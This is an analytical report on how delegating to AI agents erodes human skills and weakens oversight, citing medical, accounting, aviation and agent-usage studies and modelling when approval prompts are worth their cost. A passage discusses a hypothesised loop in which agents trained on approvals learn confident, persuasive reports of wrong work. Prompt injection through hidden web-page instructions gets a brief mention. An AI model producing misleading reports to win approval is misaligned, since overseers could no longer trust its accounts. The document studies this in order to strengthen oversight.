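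*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. Afterwards, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Their detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

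The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

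Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unassisted before the centres introduced it. Their skills may have declined more than the AI could make up for, but it seems at least as likely that something else had reduced detection there.

If the AI was the cause, it probably changed the doctors' habits rather than making them forget anything, because three months is a very short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the AI. People can probably reverse such changes much faster than they can relearn a skill.

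A Norwegian study supports that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They planned the comparison in advance but did not randomise it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did very few examinations after the AI's removal. The study was too small to rule out a modest decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm might be temporary.

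A third observational study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and more than 4,700 examinations at one centre. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, unassisted detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study's six-point drop falls far short of proving that AI makes experts worse.

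### An accounting firm after seven years of automation

Office work has a closer parallel. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. They conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm.

The task was to keep accounts of clients' fixed assets, such as cars and buildings, and work out how much value these assets lose each year. The country's accounting and tax rules give different figures. The differences add up over the years, and an accountant may struggle to trace a mismatch to its source. In 2008, AccComp bought software that did all the calculations and produced finished tax reports.

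The software worked, and over the next seven years the accountants stopped thinking about the calculations and submitted the reports without examining them. When the tax office had questions, one accountant pasted the software's suggested answers into the reply. The software could show how it reached its results, but the accountants rarely looked. AccComp also had a designated expert who attended outside training and taught the others, but one of them recalled not paying attention.

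In 2015, managers dropped the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel and found that they no longer knew how. The designated expert left soon after. The others relearned the task slowly by doing it. One found checking the figures by hand painstaking, but said it made the whole process clearer.

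An accountant with long experience of fixed assets had become unsure how to do the task. Two colleagues in the same office, who had joined at about the time the software arrived, had never developed that depth of knowledge, although they were legally responsible for many clients' records.

The study relies on people's memories, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. The researchers studied only this firm, and chose it because they had already discovered the problem there, so the study can't show how common such losses are. Still, it shows that training sessions and a built-in explanation function may not be enough to prevent them.

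The loss of skill mattered even without a software failure, because managers removed the software for unrelated reasons without realising how much their staff depended on it. Firms that use computer-use agents could face the same surprise when a supplier raises its prices, withdraws a model or changes what the agent is allowed to do.

### Skills that novices never acquire

Experimenters can study novices gaining skills much more easily than experts losing theirs, because they can randomly assign AI to people learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned it to software engineers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. AI Productivity, a site about AI tools, reports that all 52 engineers used Python weekly but had never used Trio. One group could ask GPT-4o for help in a chat window, while the other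 had web search and written documentation. Both groups had 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a 14-question quiz.

In an experiment published by Anthropic, engineers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why, the skill needed to check an agent's code.

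Making fewer mistakes may be part of why people learn less when they use AI. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that engineers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand it. A computer-use agent that fixes its own errors while the user is in another window also takes away that chance to learn.

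Other randomised trials disagree about whether access to AI is harmful overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several:

- In trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved performance at first but lowered it afterwards, when people worked alone, by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions rather than hints.
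- Contractor and Reyes gave 211 people a supervised test and found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once it was gone.
- Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved the essays of people in a 117-person trial but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

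These results suggest that the effect depends on what people ask for, and Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern. However, people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able to begin with, in which case they would have learned more anyway.

In a controlled experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. The worse performance may be because weaker solvers asked more often. Still, handing a whole task to an agent takes one sentence, so asking for the solution is about as easy as it can be.

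All these trials are short. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results alone do not establish lasting skill loss, and cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found an immediate benefit from AI and no later decline. A quiz taken straight after a 35-minute session can't show whether people would catch up after a month of using the library at work.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is an observational study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to teams for elite contests that ban AI. Perhaps they have to learn because, unlike most office workers, they know they will be tested without it.

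AI can also help novices in the long run. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed past records of six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. Six doctors is a very small sample, but the contrast with the Trio result makes sense. A system that marks a possible polyp gives trainees instant feedback on a search they are doing themselves, whereas GPT-4o could do the engineers' task for them.

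None of these experiments used a computer-use agent. Agents do more of the work than chat assistants do, so novices probably wouldn't learn more from delegating to an agent, but this is a guess.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's argument further. Their position paper from August 2026 concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four steps:

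1. Overseeing an agent well takes critical judgement, an understanding of what the agent is doing and knowledge of the task.
2. People keep these abilities by using them, and automation gives them fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives.
3. The longer people use agents, the worse they therefore get at overseeing them.
4. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval. If tired or deskilled users approve whatever reads well, agents will learn to produce confident, easily skimmed reports, which weaken users' judgement further.

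Once the accountants at AccComp had forgotten how to prepare a tax report, they couldn't have caught an error in one.

Step 2 is plausible, but its support is weaker than the paper's tone suggests. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own accounts, evidence from medicine, and a study that found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with AI. Lower brain activity during a task shows that the person is doing less of it, but not that they have lost the ability to do it.

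The slogan is also wrong about the cause of skill loss. If Casner and colleagues are right about pilots who follow along, people lose skill because they stop doing the work, and careful oversight slows the loss. To show that overseeing makes people worse, researchers would have to compare people who supervise an agent with people who let it run unchecked. The supervisors would probably keep more of their skill.

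Step 3 mixes tiredness with lost skill. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they can't have forgotten within an hour what a dangerous command looks like. A tired reviewer needs a break, while one who has lost the skill needs practice or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, but an employer has to know which problem its reviewers have.

Step 4 is the most original and the least tested. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and present no measurements of it. The loop doesn't require any loss of skill, because it would work just as well with experts who approve without reading. This makes it more serious than the slogan makes it sound. Developers could test it now by checking whether training on approvals makes agents' reports more persuasive when the work is wrong.

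Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first reply is good, but rapid progress could also reduce the problem by leaving fewer errors for people to catch.

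### When losing a skill does no harm

People have long given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention handwriting after the arrival of typing, and changing gear after automatic transmissions. They accept that organisations must let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, because maintaining them takes time people could spend learning something more useful. Likewise, a passenger who forgets where to find an airline's refund form has lost nothing of value.

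The time that delegation frees can also be valuable. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Of these, 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, mostly building and directing agents. These are self-reports, and doing new work with AI doesn't prove that the developers could do it alone. But a study that tests only the old skill won't measure any skills people learned instead.

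People don't always use the time that automation frees well. Automation is supposed to let pilots concentrate on the progress of the flight, but in the simulator they thought about something unrelated 20% of the time with the flight computer and 5% without it. An employee at AccComp said that automation left time to understand the subject in more depth, but the opposite happened with fixed assets.

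The objection that skill loss is harmless holds when nobody will need the skill to do the task, check the machine's work or learn something else. AccComp's accountants needed the skill throughout to check the reports they signed, but they could not check them. In 2015 they also needed it to do the task themselves, which nobody had expected.

Even so, automating may have been the right decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software saved an accountant nine hours a month for seven years, or 756 hours in total, and that relearning the task took 80 hours. Losing a skill can be worthwhile even if the person has to relearn it, provided they get the time to do so and no client suffers meanwhile.

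### What each level leaves people to practise

A suggestion-only agent protects its user's skills less than it appears to. The engineers who learned less about Trio used something close to one, an assistant that answered in a chat window. Bainbridge made the same point in 1983, writing that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent". Copying an agent's answer into a form gives a person no practice in working out that answer. People keep more of the skill if they work out their own answer first, or if the agent supplies the rules and evidence and leaves the answer to them.

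Under confirm-before-act, people can practise judging the agent's actions only if they read the prompts. Reviewing a plan might preserve more skill than approving single clicks, though nobody has tested this. To judge a plan, the person has to think through the order of the whole job, and the pilots found it hardest to keep track of a procedure.

Under full autonomy, people don't do the work themselves, and they use their judgment only if they check the finished work. AccComp's software was close to this level for calculations, so its accountants are the closest thing to a long-term example. It seems reasonable to expect skills to fade most at this level, but no experiment has compared the three levels.

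There is even less evidence on long-term use. None of the studies above measured what people could do alone before and after months of using a computer-use agent. A useful trial would test how well office workers perform without an agent, randomly assign them to one of the three levels, and test them again after six months and after a year. Separate tests would cover doing the task, spotting errors in finished work, and knowing the particular accounts or clients. Until someone runs such a trial, nobody can say how quickly these skills fade or whether an hour of manual work a month would be enough to keep them.

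### An accounts clerk and her agent

Suppose an accounts clerk matches 400 supplier invoices a month to orders and payments. About one in 200 is a duplicate that the supplier has resent under a new number. Working by hand, she sees about 24 duplicates a year and gets good at recognising them.

Her firm then gives the job to a fully autonomous computer-use agent, which catches 95% of the duplicates and leaves about one a year for her to notice. If a better model catches 99%, she will see one roughly every four years. These are the duplicates the agent missed, so they are probably also the hardest to recognise.

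The firm may still be better off even if the clerk completely loses the skill. If she used to catch 90% of duplicates, she missed two or three a year. The agent catches 95%, so it misses about one. Anyone who objects to the agent because the clerk will lose her skill has to explain why that matters when the firm pays fewer duplicates than before.

Skill loss matters because an agent can fail on many tasks at once. A large supplier might change the layout of its invoices, causing the agent to misread every reference number, or the agent might be unavailable for the last week of the financial year. The clerk would then have to match hundreds of invoices after seeing only one duplicate in the past year.

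She has also lost track of the suppliers. In June, one agreed to take £1,200 off its next bill, and the agent recorded the credit. In September, she sees what looks like an underpayment and starts to investigate. The explanation is in an email she could find in two minutes, but she has no reason to look for it.

A trainee who joined after the agent was introduced is worse off than the clerk, who can regain her skill over time, as AccComp's accountants did. The trainee has seen only the few invoices the agent couldn't match and has little idea what a normal month looks like.

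With confirm-before-act, the clerk would see all 400 matches but get practice only from those she examined. With suggestion-only, she would enter each match herself, but could do so without comparing the invoice to the order. Whichever level the firm chooses, it can test what its staff still know by asking the clerk and the trainee each to reconcile one supplier's account without the agent.

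## Changing the level of autonomy over time

The accounts clerk's firm can change the agent's level of autonomy over time. It could give the clerk some of the agent's invoices each month so that she stays in practice, or let the agent do more alone once it has a good record. Human factors researchers have studied such changes since the 1980s, partly as a remedy for the inattention and skill loss that constant automation can cause.

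### Adaptive, adaptable and fixed

In *adaptive automation*, the system changes its own level of autonomy in response to events or the person's state, whereas in *adaptable automation*, the person changes it. The agent in the flight task would be adaptive if it started asking before every click because the airline's site had returned an error. Letting the passenger switch off those prompts when tired of them would make it adaptable as well.

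A fixed rule that sets different levels of autonomy for different actions is neither adaptive nor adaptable. Claude in Chrome scrolls freely and refuses to make payments, and those rules stay the same over time. "Ask before paying more than £500" is also a fixed rule, because the same payment always gets the same treatment. "After one failed payment, ask before every action for the rest of the session" is adaptive, because a click that needed no approval before the failure needs it afterwards. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) makes the same distinction between static allocation, which designers settle in advance, and dynamic allocation, which can change during use.

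Products mix fixed, adaptive and adaptable autonomy. Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules to reading files, returns to prompting the user for approval after repeated blocks (adaptive), and lets the user leave the mode at any time (adaptable).

### What can trigger a change

| Trigger | Example from older systems | Possible use in a computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A fighter aircraft's computer takes over just before the aircraft would hit the ground | The airline's site returns an error, so the agent asks before each further click |
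| The person's state | A car hands back some control when the driver stops paying attention | The passenger switches to another window, so the agent holds "Confirm change" until they return |
| The person's performance | A simulator gives a monitoring task back to someone who has missed too many faults | A reviewer misses two planted errors, so the agent sends fewer and more detailed prompts |
| The system's own uncertainty | A naval system leaves the operator to classify targets it has trouble identifying | The agent finds two bookings under one name and asks which to change |
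| Time | Automation and manual control alternate on a schedule | The clerk matches one batch of invoices by hand each month |

Event-based triggers are the easiest to build because software can usually detect the events. The fighter aircraft in the table has saved several lives, according to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research on people working with AI, though the aircraft may also make pilots more complacent.

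A person's state can be a reason to raise or lower the level of autonomy. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, explains that a car could give an inattentive driver more to do and an overloaded one less. But reading someone's state from their heart rate or pupils is still so unreliable that Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, simulated that part of their system and predicted workload from the tasks on the screen instead. A desktop agent can more easily check whether its window is in front, which can show that nobody is looking at it but can't confirm that somebody is.

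Adaptive systems also need a rule for returning to the previous level of autonomy. Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to this than to the initial switch, even though autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have contributed to accidents. Agent permissions have the opposite problem, because a user can grant "Always allow" with one click and it can remain in effect indefinitely.

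### Ten minutes of manual control

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the best-known experiment on temporary manual control. The experiment ran for three half-hour sessions in the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency study, with automation monitoring the engine.

In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took it over, and the control groups never did. Everyone had caught few failures in the first 40 minutes with automation. After the period of manual control, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than before.

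Giving everyone a turn at manual control worked, so a designer may not need to measure anyone's performance first. It may have worked because handling the gauges reminded people what a fault looks like, or simply because it broke the monotony. The benefit was tracked for less than an hour, so it remains unclear whether a manual turn would make anyone more careful days later.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied how the level of automation interacts with the length of automated periods. Participants controlled a changing process by hand, and automation at a low, intermediate or high level took over for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Other conditions were entirely manual or fully automated. All participants also had a secondary monitoring task.

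The level of automation mainly determined how well people did the main task and how much they understood of it. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels improved their situation awareness but not their performance or workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected perceived workload and performance on the second task, which improved as that share rose. The two effects did not simply add up, since the best level did not give its best results at the best share of time.

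This result is discouraging for a firm that hopes to fix inattention by running a fully autonomous agent part-time. If it holds for computer-use agents, shorter periods of automation would keep the clerk busier without making her much more aware of the state of the accounts. To improve her awareness, the firm would have to change what the agent does while it is running. The 1996 result is more encouraging, but it concerns how well people caught faults in a task they had just done by hand, which is narrower than awareness.

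### The meta-analysis of 35 studies

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared changing levels of automation with a fixed level or with manual work. The results, as Hedges' g, all favour changing levels:

| Outcome | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety measures, such as awareness and recovery from failures | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
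| Workload (positive means lower) | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

A g of 0.35 means that the average person using automation that changes level would do better than about 64% of people without it. Johnson reports that triggers based on the person's state produced the largest gains and triggers based on performance produced the smallest and least consistent ones, but gives no figures for that comparison.

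There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. They come from a single-author conference paper. The three intervals are exactly the same width, which would be a strange coincidence given that different sets of studies measured the outcomes in different ways. In the method section, Johnson promises statistics on how much the studies disagreed, but the results include none. Johnson also says Kaber and Endsley found that intermediate automation improved performance, when they found that it didn't.

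Even if the averages are right, they don't show whether the system or the user should change the level, because Johnson counted switching by either one as adaptive. None of the 35 studies measured long-term skill retention, but two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between changing and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

### Who should hold the switch

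Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, argues that the person should decide when the level of automation changes (adaptable automation), rather than the system (adaptive automation). In summarising the case for this, the National Academies report that the few studies comparing the two approaches have generally found that adaptable automation gives lower workload, better performance and happier users. One likely reason is that people who make a change themselves can see it coming and prepare for it.

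One of the more careful comparisons, by Sauer and colleagues in 2012, found a smaller advantage. In their study, 36 people ran a simulated industrial process for four hours, partly under loud noise. The level of automation changed in response to events for some participants and in response to their own performance for others. The rest changed it themselves. No arrangement clearly produced better performance. People who changed the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because they could tell they were doing badly whenever the automation took over.

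Planting errors to test reviewers is a sound way to measure what share of errors they catch. But an employer who also tightens the controls whenever a reviewer misses one could make reviewers more anxious without making them better at reviewing.

The argument against letting people set the level of autonomy themselves is that switching takes attention, and they need help most when they have none to spare. The National Academies cite research in which operators became too busy to change the level, and Feigh and colleagues make the same objection. Another experiment by Sauer and colleagues slightly weakens this argument. Sixty people could change the level freely, were prompted to choose, or were required to choose. They generally picked more automation when it was noisy, so people do switch under stress. Requiring a choice had a marginal advantage over the other two.

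Using more automation under stress is probably sensible in a process simulation. With a computer-use agent, it could mean that a person with forty unread emails clicks "always allow" to stop the prompts. That gives the agent more freedom when the person is least able to check its work, and the permission lasts long after the busy period ends.

Vogl and colleagues tested a compromise in which the system proposes a change and the person accepts it. Twenty-four US Army aviators performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once. When the workload estimate got too high, the system either suggested automating a task or took it over without asking. Aviators understood the situation much better after voluntary handoffs than after automatic ones (p < 0.001), and they trusted the automation more appropriately. Displays that explained what the automation was doing and why, which Johnson recommends for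 every adaptive system, increased their workload. Vogl and colleagues suggest offering these explanations on demand. The tasks were abstract and the workload estimate was artificial, so the study is better evidence about handoffs than about real cockpits.

For computer-use agents, the best rule seems to be that the software may lower the agent's autonomy by itself, but only the person may raise it. A mistaken reduction only adds a few unnecessary prompts, whereas a mistaken increase can lose the person a booking. The software still shouldn't lower autonomy too readily, because an agent that drops to confirm-before-act at every minor problem will produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. An exception makes sense when waiting for consent would be fatal, as in the fighter aircraft. Little office work is too urgent to wait for consent, and for the rare case that is, such as buying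 tickets that sell out in seconds, the person can give permission in advance.

### Planned manual turns

Scheduled practice is an obvious remedy for the skill loss seen in accountants and pilots, and one experiment tested it over weeks instead of minutes. Volz (2018) had students do flight-planning calculations, such as heading and fuel use, in five sessions over nine weeks. Of the 59 students recruited, 46 finished. One group always calculated by hand, a second alternated between manual and automated sessions, and a third used the automated method in all but the first and last sessions.

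The group that had relied on automation lost the most skill and found the final manual session the hardest. The alternating group lost less, and the all-manual group lost the least. This is the most direct evidence that manual turns help, but none of the students had planned a flight before, and a skill learned a few weeks ago may fade much faster than one used for twenty years. The groups also differed in how often they practised and how long they had gone without practice before the last session, so an employer can't use the result to decide whether a short turn every week is better than a long one every quarter.

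Volz also interviewed pilots, who described an easier kind of practice. They let the software do the exact calculation but estimated the answer themselves, so they would notice a badly wrong figure. The pilots thought beginners tended to accept whatever the software produced, even when an input was mistyped. The clerk could do something similar with the agent still on, by taking a minute to write down roughly what she expects a supplier's balance to be before she opens the agent's version.

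Planning manual turns includes considering which cases the person will see. Suppose the clerk matches 40 of the 400 monthly invoices by hand. If one invoice in 200 is a duplicate, she will see one about every five months, which is too rarely to practice spotting them. The firm would do better to add a few old duplicates to her batch. A random sample is still useful for keeping up with the suppliers, because it might include the £1,200 credit that the agent recorded in June.

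### Agents that stop to ask

An agent's own uncertainty is an attractive trigger for changing its level of autonomy because the person doesn't have to do anything until the agent has a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in interactive Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

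The agent's reasons for stopping are more informative than the number of stops. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it asked for diagnostic information or test results, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. In another 12% it lacked passwords or access, and in 11% it sought approval before an action. These are mostly cases where the agent can detect that it needs something from the user. When users interrupted, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction that the agent lacked.

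Uncertainty is a good trigger for asking the user about ambiguous instructions, but it works poorly for confident mistakes, because an agent that has misread 14 May as 15 May has no uncertainty to report. The agents in *OSWorld2.0* also often guessed when they should have asked, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To judge the trigger, a developer would need to know the share of failed runs in which the agent had asked a relevant question before the mistake.

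### How users' habits change with experience

Most changes of level happen without any formal scheme, because users relax as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's data on people who started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops.

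Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something needs redirecting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same figures but emphasizes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The increase in automatic approval could have raised the interruption rate even if no one became more watchful. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by clicking "Deny", so they have little reason to interrupt. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't, regardless of experience. Moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would then be enough to raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. A gap this large is probably unrealistic, but a smaller one would explain part of the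 increase.

The users with the most sessions are also unusual. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February 2026, a user had to average about five a day, which excludes anyone who had a bad experience and gave up. By default, the agent asked before each action at the time, so part of the shift is people changing a setting they never liked. 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without checking whether its work is correct.

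The data don't include a count of the wrong actions that nobody interrupted, so a 9% interruption rate is compatible with both excellent and terrible supervision. Coding is also a favourable case, as Anthropic acknowledges, because programmers can run tests on the result.

On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This is understandable, because approving every step of a long job is impractical, but it means that agents get less supervision on the tasks where they have the most chances to go wrong.

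### Whether a good record earns more autonomy

The natural reason to give an agent more autonomy is that it has done well so far. Employers treat new staff this way, and past performance should count for something. Anthropic goes further and describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but with a 50% success rate, which is a poor standard for leaving an agent alone with someone's accounts.

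A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent fails independently on a share *p* of its runs, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%. So after 100 clean runs, a user can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. For long clean records, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

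| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one run a week | Time needed at 400 runs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2 years | 1 week |
| 300 | 0.99% | 6 years | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 19 years | 2.5 months |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 58 years | 7.5 months |

The true failure rate could be far below this bound, but an agent that fails 3% of the time would still be expected to fail about three times in the next 100 runs. That is acceptable for compiling lists of recipes but not for paying suppliers, and a person who delegates one payment a week may never collect enough runs to rule out a failure rate that high.

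The upper bound on the failure rate is higher when checks miss some failures. If checks catch 54% of failures, as in the Microsoft study of finished work, the bound after 100 apparently clean runs rises to 5.5%. If the record consists of 100 prompts that the user approved, and the user would have refused only 13.6% of bad prompts, as Anthropic's testers did, the bound is about 22%. A record can even look better as supervision gets worse, because a user who stops checking no longer finds errors.

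An agent's record is also evidence only about the kinds of actions and situations it covers. Only 0.8% of the actions on Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible. If that share held for a particular user, and the actions were independent, there would be a 45% chance that a run of 100 actions contained no irreversible ones. Such a record is very weak evidence about whether the agent should send emails or delete files without asking. It is even weaker evidence about how the agent would handle hostile websites, since an agent that has never encountered a prompt injection has not shown that it can resist one.

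An agent's past success is also a less reliable guide when it moves to a new website. An agent may have rebooked 100 flights with one airline without ever encountering the pre-ticked insurance box on a second airline's site. The same problem can arise if the first airline redesigns its site overnight. Those 100 runs were also less independent than the formula assumes, because they all tested the agent on the same few pages.

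Model updates are harder to deal with because the user may not notice them. The product keeps its name and permissions when the model behind it changes. If a developer replaces the model every three months, someone who runs one task a week gets 13 runs per model. Even if all 13 succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 21%. The old record is still some evidence, since a new version will usually be at least as good on average, but it may make different errors.

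The best defense of track records is that users don't have to rely on their own. A developer sees millions of runs, so it could establish a failure rate of one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean runs, within a user's first month. This solves the problem of small numbers, but it helps only if somebody checks the results properly and the pooled runs include the sites and kinds of action the user cares about. A developer that wanted users to widen permissions on this basis would have to publish failure rates by type of action for each new version.

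In the meantime, it is reasonable to give an agent with a good record a narrow permission, for one kind of action on one site, which lapses when the model changes. The clerk's firm can renew such a permission easily. It keeps 300 old invoices with known answers, runs the new model on them in a copy of the accounts system, and lets the model work in the real system if it makes no mistakes. The passenger can't test a new model this way, because nobody can cancel the same flight again to see whether the model rebooks it correctly.

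## Which tasks suit which level of autonomy

A user who gives an agent permission for one kind of action at a time has to know which kinds need approval. That depends mainly on seven features of the task.

| Feature | Suits more autonomy | Suits less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the possible loss | A badly sorted reading list | A month's rent sent to the wrong account |
| Whether anyone can undo it | An edit to a document with a version history | An email that a client has read |
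| How easily people see an error | A photo cropped in the wrong place | A flight missing from a list |
| How often the agent errs | A form it has filled in correctly thousands of times | A website it has never used |
| How far the right answer depends on the person's preferences | Yesterday's exchange rate | Which hotel to book |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Files the user wrote | Incoming email and product reviews |
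| Whether the person must keep the skill | Finding a refund form | Checking tax returns that they sign |

The size of a possible loss and its reversibility should be considered together, because what matters is the loss that remains after people have tried to fix the mistake. If an agent books the wrong $300 flight and the airline will change it for $40, the loss is $40 if the passenger notices in time and $300 if they don't. Some repairs don't fully undo the harm, and researchers have begun to study these. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has 30 people rate how agents respond after doing damage, such as sending a spam email.

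Error rates should come from records, because people estimate them poorly. Many participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment thought filling a shopping cart was too trivial to need much checking, although agents often failed at it.

When a task depends on preferences, it may be unclear whether the agent made an error. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, an agent booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether that was a mistake.

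An agent's past error rate is less useful when the agent reads untrusted content. Mistakes such as misreading one date in a thousand are more or less accidental, but someone who hides instructions in a web page chooses when to attack and what to target.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how several of these features combine. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss that nobody can recover, *d* the catch rate, and *k* the cost of one prompt, which is mostly the person's time. The average cost per action is then:

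- full autonomy: *pL*
- confirm-before-act: *k* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

On average the prompt prevents a loss of *pdL*, so it is worth showing when *pdL* is greater than *k*.

Suppose the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the person catches half of its errors, and each prompt costs $0.10. People in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per prompt, which costs about $0.10 at $45 an hour.

| Unrecoverable loss | Full autonomy | Confirm-before-act | Cheaper option |
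|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.02 | $0.11 | Full autonomy |
| $200 | $2.00 | $1.10 | Confirm-before-act |

The two options cost the same when *L* equals *k*/(*pd*), which is $20 here. With an agent that errs a tenth as often, the break-even loss would be $200.

The prompt's design changes both *k* and *d*. At the same hourly rate, Hossain and colleagues' short description cost about $0.20 of a person's time, and people caught 45% of unsafe requests. A longer version that stated the consequence cost about $0.42, and people caught 76%. If the agent errs 1% of the time, the longer version is worth its extra cost once the possible loss exceeds about $70.

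Each additional prompt also makes the person worse at answering the others, so the catch rate falls as prompts multiply. Anthropic's testers had catch rates of roughly 17% early in a session and 5% late in one. At those rates, the break-even loss rises from $20 to $59 and then to $200.

In a session with ten actions that could each lose $200 and 90 that could each lose $2, never asking the user costs $21.80 on average, while asking about only the ten $200 actions costs $12.80. If asking about all 100 lowers the catch rate from 50% to 20%, the average cost rises to $27.44, which is worse than never asking. The 20% is an assumption, but a designer who adds prompts for safety also makes an assumption, that the catch rate won't fall.

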